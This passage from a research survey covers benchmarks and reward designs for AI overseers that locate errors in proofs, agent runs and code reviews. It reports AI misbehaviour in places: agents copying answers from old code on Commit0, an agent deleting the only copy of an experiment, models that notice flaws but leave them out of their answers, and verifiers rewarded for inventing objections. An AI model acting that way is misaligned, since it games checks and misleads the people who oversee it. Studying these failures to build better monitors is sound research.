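Newer tests differ mainly in how they treat the steps after the first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026), which covers science and logic, requires only the earliest error because it is hard to judge later steps that rely on a wrong conclusion. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, has a rule for such steps. A step that only restates an earlier error can count as correct, but a step that uses the error to reach a new conclusion counts as wrong and gets the same error type as the original. If step 7 of a proof wrongly concludes that x = y and step 8 builds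 on it, this rule marks step 8 as a consequence of step 7. A tester could then give partial credit to a critic that names step 8.

Labelling every step also changes the score expected from guessing. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) uses Hard2Verify, a set of hard mathematics solutions in which about 3.9 of every 9.3 steps are wrong, so picking one step at random would find a wrong one 42% of the time. The strongest process reward models, which rate each step of a solution, have a step-level balanced F1 between 0.35 and 0.60. If that score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong ones, tossing a coin for each step would score 0.50. The set's roughly 780 wrong steps come from only about 200 solutions, so a tester should resample solutions instead of steps when calculating a confidence interval.

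### Agent tests without successful runs

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that Who&When cannot measure false alarms, because all 184 of its runs failed. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues also scores only failed runs, so blaming a step in every successful run would not lower a monitor's score on either benchmark. Both measure the height of the LROC curve at its last point, where the overseer flags everything.

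The larger Who&When Pro has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's builders planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. Adding the successful originals to the test would therefore give each failed run a matching clean one. Without them, *ReCast* had to take 1,044 successful runs from another collection to train its method.

The 12,326 runs may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would, since several can come from one original. Zhao and colleagues left the set out of *CatchBench* partly because its documentation didn't identify which runs shared a source. *ReCast* works around this by grouping runs that have the same task and reference answer, and a tester could resample the same groups.

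TRAIL, another set of agent logs with human labels, has 148 logs. Even if all of them were clean and a monitor flagged none, the monitor's true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, which is too high for a monitor that checks thousands of runs a day. A set this small needs many more clean runs before it is useful for choosing a threshold.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces Traverse, a benchmark of 1,423 failed and successful runs by agents doing software engineering, computer use and science, with 44,341 steps in total. Two annotators looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on whether there was a mistake (Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and on which step it was (0.73).

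The best of six frontier models located the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A random guess would be right 3% of the time in a 30-step run, which is about the average length, so the models did get some information from the runs, though a rule that guesses from position alone is a stricter comparison. Every model's verdicts were also biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing too many failures. A test made only of failed runs could not have detected the bias toward flagging correct ones.

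A tester who adds successful runs may still be adding runs that contain mistakes. In 30.5% of runs, agents recovered from their first mistake and completed the task. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the run still counted as solved. If a tester labels runs by their final outcome, catching this deletion counts as a false alarm. Someone has to check the steps before labeling a run clean.

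### Monitors that give only a verdict

In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with acceptable responses to the same tasks. They measured how often 22 models missed misbehaviour and how often they raised false alarms. Because each monitor answers yes or no, these two rates give one point on an ROC curve for each monitor. Yang and colleagues state that they test whether a monitor detects misbehaviour, not whether it can locate it.

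In one of the two formats, a monitor that reports misbehaviour must also quote the evidence. For violations of safety rules and permissions, this requirement reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. Asking a monitor to locate the misbehaviour can therefore change its verdict. If experts marked the offending passages, the existing quotations would be a good starting point for testing whether monitors locate misbehaviour correctly.

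Some of the misbehaviour in the set may have no particular location. In sycophancy, for example, a model gives in to a hint about the answer it is expected to give, and this may affect the whole response. Asking for evidence helped little with sycophancy. ROC analysis may be the right choice for such items, as it is for a lung disease that spreads through the tissue.

Even a full ROC curve doesn't measure whether a monitor located the flaw. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) tested four monitors that read complete agent runs and rated them for cheating. GPT-5.4-mini had an AUC of 0.967, a score that doesn't depend on which actions it blamed. When the researchers added six examples of cheating to its prompt, the AUC fell to 0.926, and the share of cheating runs it caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 58%.

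### How much a reviewer has to read

*Hodoscope* is a tool for finding misbehaviour that nobody has described yet. It compares groups of agent runs, such as runs by different models on one benchmark, and picks out actions that are unusually common in one group. A person then decides whether those actions are a problem. On the coding benchmark Commit0, this process uncovered agents reading old versions of the code and copying the answer. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, one model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

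Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect, in the order the tool suggests, before reaching the first confirmed problem:

| Test | With Hodoscope | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

An action counts only if it is itself misbehaviour, so another action from the same run is a false mark. The measure is therefore a form of location scoring, and it corresponds directly to the time a reviewer spends. The random order is also a proper guessing baseline. On ImpossibleBench, 1.1% of the actions are misbehaviour, so a reviewer checking actions in random order should need to check about 91 to find one.

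The measure stops at the first hit, although Zhong and colleagues also count hits among the first 20 actions. Ten hits could all be instances of one trick, so counting the different problems found would be more informative. All three collections contained a known problem. Running the tool on a collection without one would show how long a reviewer might search when there is nothing to find.

### Scoring the diagnosis only after detection

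*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,146 flawed questions, most of them with images. In some, the text contradicted the picture, and in others the image was missing. The models were not told to look for flaws. On average, they pointed one out in 33.2% of cases, and only those cases were scored for diagnosis, from 0 to 2.

GPT-5.1 had the best diagnosis score for the flaws it noticed, 1.79 compared with 1.47 for Qwen3-VL-235B, but it noticed 31.7% of the flaws while Qwen noticed 60.0%. If missed flaws count as zero, GPT-5.1 earned 28% of the possible credit for diagnosis and Qwen earned 44%. A diagnosis score that excludes missed flaws can favour a model that comments only on the obvious ones. The benchmark's combined score avoids this by multiplying the detection rate by the quality of the diagnosis and the proposed remedy.

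Every question has a flaw, so the combined score doesn't penalize a model for objecting to everything. Qwen may be better at noticing problems or may just object more often. The flawed questions were made from existing benchmark questions, so each could be paired with its unflawed original to measure how often a model objects when nothing is wrong.

The same study found that models sometimes noticed flaws without reporting them. In five models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning identified 47% of the flaws on average, but the final answers mentioned only 28%. A model asked to review work has less reason to leave flaws out, but the result further supports asking overseers to report their weak suspicions too.

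### Matching code reviews to known bugs

Earlier tests of AI code review compared the AI's comments with the wording of human comments. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real bugs with known fixes from open-source Python projects, each traced to the pull request (a proposed change to the code) that introduced it. The AI reviewer sees that pull request and the whole repository. A language model then judges whether any of the reviewer's comments identifies the bug or directly relates to it.

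The best systems, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, found 33.7% and 33.0% of the 174 bugs when each criticized and revised its own review. With a sample this small, each figure is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the two are effectively tied. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found only 8.1%, though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how useful its comments were would not notice that it missed more than 90% of the bugs.

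Every pull request in the set has a known bug, so the test shows how often a reviewer finds one but not how often it objects to sound code. The usefulness rate is a share of comments, so a reviewer that writes one comment per pull request can have the same rate as one that writes twenty. Reporting the number of false alarms per pull request would fix this. Repairing the known bugs could provide cleaner versions of the same pull requests for testing how often a reviewer objects to sound code, though other bugs may remain.

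The score also depends on the matcher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the majority of three developers on 71.7% of 60 comments, while pairs of developers agreed on 48% to 75%. When Pereira and colleagues scored all the reviews with three different models, the models agreed on which systems were better but gave them different scores.

Other code-review tests have stricter ways to match comments. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) counts a match only if a human judge can quote the part of the AI's review that raises the same concern. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) divides comments into confirmed, plausible and fabricated. A correct concern that no human reviewer raised counts as plausible, while a report of a bug that doesn't exist counts as fabricated. This keeps good comments from being marked as false because the answer key is incomplete, although someone still has to judge whether each plausible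 concern is correct.

| Test | What it measures | What it leaves out | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, *LSR-Ben* | One LROC point | Ratings, and how often a rejection names the wrong step | Ask for a rating and report verdict and location separately |
| Who&When, Who&When Pro | Share of flaws located when the overseer knows the run failed | False alarms | Add successful runs and check their steps |
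| TRAIL | Where errors occur in 148 logs | A precise false-alarm rate | Add many clean logs |
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | One ROC point | Location and reason | Ask for a rating and score the quoted evidence |
| *Hodoscope* | Actions read before the first hit | How many different problems the reviewer finds, and time wasted on clean collections | Count different problems and add a clean collection |
| *MMPCBench* | Detection, then the reason for detected flaws | False alarms | Add the original questions |
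| *CR-Bench-v2* | Share of known bugs hit, and share of comments that are useful | False marks on sound code | Add repaired code and count false marks per item |

### Why a verdict reward encourages invented errors

Developers often train overseers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the ones that get a high reward. If the reward depends only on the verdict, an overseer that rejects a flawed proof gets the same reward whether its objection is real or invented.

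Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe this problem in training a proof verifier. Experts had scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it had a fatal flaw. The verifier listed the issues it found and predicted the score. With *s* as the expert's score and *s*′ as the verifier's prediction, the main part of the reward was

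R_score = 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

A second part, R_format, gave no reward to answers without the required layout. In the twelve-step proof with a fatal error in step 7, a verifier could predict 0, wrongly place the error in step 3 and still receive the full reward.

A verifier that suspects a flaw but can't find it has a reason to do this. Suppose it thinks there is a chance *p* that a proof is flawed, and for simplicity let every score be 0 or 1. Accepting the proof earns 1 − *p* on average. If a right verdict with an invented reason earns a fraction *c* of the full reward, rejecting the proof earns *cp*. Inventing an objection pays better when

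*p* > 1 / (1 + *c*)

| Reward for a right verdict with an invented reason | Inventing pays when the chance of a flaw is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (only the verdict counts) | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 83% |
| 0 | Never |

### Adding a second model to check the reasons

Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the issues in a verifier's report exist and whether they justify its score. Experts graded a sample of reports to provide the training data. The verifier's reward then became

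R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Multiplying the parts means that a good verdict can't make up for a false reason. If the meta-verifier gives the objection to step 3 a grade of 0, the verifier earns nothing, just as if it had accepted the proof. A meta-verifier that wrongly approved one invented objection in five would correspond to the 0.2 row of the table.

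The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. A test that scored only verdicts would have shown no benefit from the new reward. But the meta-verifier assigned these grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the rise could come from reports tailored to the way the meta-verifier grades, so grades from experts who took no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

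The product reward may also discourage verifiers from reporting uncertainty. A verifier that estimates a 70% chance that a proof is flawed, but can't find the flaw, does best under the 0.2 row by accepting the proof. A separate rating for the whole proof would let it report that estimate without making up an error.

*AdvancedMathBench* rewards reasons in a similar way, but its matcher also has the experts' notes on each proof. If the reward follows the benchmark's own grades, a right verdict with a poor explanation still earns half, which leaves more incentive to invent. The researchers tested each change to the training in turn on 94 proofs that the verifier had not seen. These results count only the verdict:

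| Stage | Valid proofs accepted (%) | Invalid proofs rejected (%) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Reward for the verdict and reason | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More hard proofs with expert labels | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accept only if eight separate checks all accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

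Rewarding the verifier for giving the right reason also improved its verdicts, unlike in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The gain of 4.8 points on invalid proofs is encouraging but small, fewer than five of the 94 proofs. The reward did almost nothing for valid proofs, and the verifier still rejected a third of them. Adding the repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples fixed that. On this evidence, a developer with a limited budget should add clean work to the training data before building an elaborate reward, though doing both is preferable.

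A developer may not need a second language model to check whether a verifier has located an error in an image. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) compares rewards based on written explanations with rewards based on boxes drawn around the error. A program can measure how well two boxes overlap, but the overlap doesn't show whether the verifier has correctly identified what is wrong inside the box.

Training on verdicts can also produce a narrow skill. When Yang and colleagues trained a small model on insecure code, its miss rate for that kind of code fell from 59% to zero, with few false alarms. But its miss rate rose to 86% on programs that exploited loopholes in a task. The model may have learned features of the insecure examples that don't carry over. Because the training used only verdicts, the experiment can't show whether labels for the evidence would have helped.

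### What the labels cost and what they buy

How much extra work a location label takes depends on how the tester gets the verdict. An expert who rejects a proof has already found an error and can write down the step in seconds. If the tester planted the flaw, they already know where it is. But if a program checks whether an agent succeeded, the verdict takes almost no effort, and someone then has to read the run to find the mistake. Having two experts label each of 200 items would take about 190 hours in total, at the 29 minutes per question that clinicians needed in *FindTheFlaws*.

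Labelling for training can take far more work than labelling for a test. PRM800K, a training set, needed 800,000 human labels to cover 12,000 problems, or about 67 per problem. *ScalePRM* avoids this work by having a model check each solution 16 times and taking a majority vote on every step. The resulting labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. A model trained on the majority-vote labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while one trained on labels from a checker that had the correct answers scored 66.4.

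*ScalePRM*'s explanation for the difference is much like the one for the physics monitors' mistakes. A checker that knew the final answer tended to approve flawed steps when the answer was right and reject sound steps when the answer was wrong.

Majority votes are good enough for training but risky to use as a test's answer key. If errors were independent and each label had an 89% chance of being right, a ten-step solution would have all its labels right only 31% of the time. All 16 votes also come from one model, so they can repeat the same mistake, and adding more votes won't fix that.

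Shao and colleagues automated labelling too. Their system checks each proof many times, then checks the reported issues. It gives the proof the lowest score that enough valid reports support, and discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, the system replaced human labels entirely, and they found that it agreed well with experts.

Location labels can be used to train verifiers that help agents solve more tasks. Rahman and colleagues used theirs to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter verifier that located mistakes better than the frontier models. When Scout chose among several attempts by the same agent, the share of tasks solved rose by 8.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench (to 90.2%), 2.4 on SWE-bench (to 78.0%) and 3.1 on BixBench (to 53.2%). Comparing Scout with a verifier trained only on the outcomes of the same runs would show how much of this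 gain came from the location labels.

Scoring location makes a test's comparison of overseers more precise. Chakraborty's simulations suggested that it could add about as much precision as using 2.5 times as many items. If that held for AI overseers, location labels would be worth buying as long as each cost less than 2.5 times as much as a verdict label. The real break-even point is probably lower, since overseers vary as well as items.

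### A minimum report for a new evaluation

A reader of an evaluation should be able to work out what the overseer had to do, what counted as success and how much luck could explain. This example uses invented results for a critic tested on 150 flawed twelve-step proofs, each with one error, and 150 repaired twins:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Response format | Any number of marks, each rated from 0 to 100; the critic reports every suspicion rated 5 or more |
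| Acceptance rule | Strict: right step and right reason. Loose: right step |
| Matcher's errors | Accepts 3% of misses and rejects 2% of hits, compared with two experts |
| Guessing baseline | A random step is right 8% of the time and the best position rule 14%; the critic's highest-rated mark is on the right step 55% of the time |
| Curve and area | AFROC area of 0.71 under the strict rule and 0.76 under the loose one, with both curves published |
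| Result at the chosen threshold | 62% of flaws hit under the strict rule |
| False marks on clean items | 0.4 per clean proof; 25% of clean proofs have at least one |
| Variation by source | Standard error of the strict area: 0.030 from proofs, 0.020 from prompt wording, 0.005 from repeated runs |

Together, the three sources of variation give a standard error of 0.036, so the interval for the strict area runs from 0.64 to 0.78. This interval applies only to the critic tested. Repeated runs add almost nothing to the standard error, so the tester should add more proofs next, and then more prompts.

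Simpler uses can have a simpler reporting format. A test with one flaw per item, where the overseer must mark one location, should report the area under the LROC curve. A test of an overseer used only as a gate needs only the ROC curve and the result at the chosen threshold. If the overseer gives no ratings, the tester can report the single point without an area. Publishing every mark with the matcher's decision would let others apply a different acceptance rule without running the overseer again.
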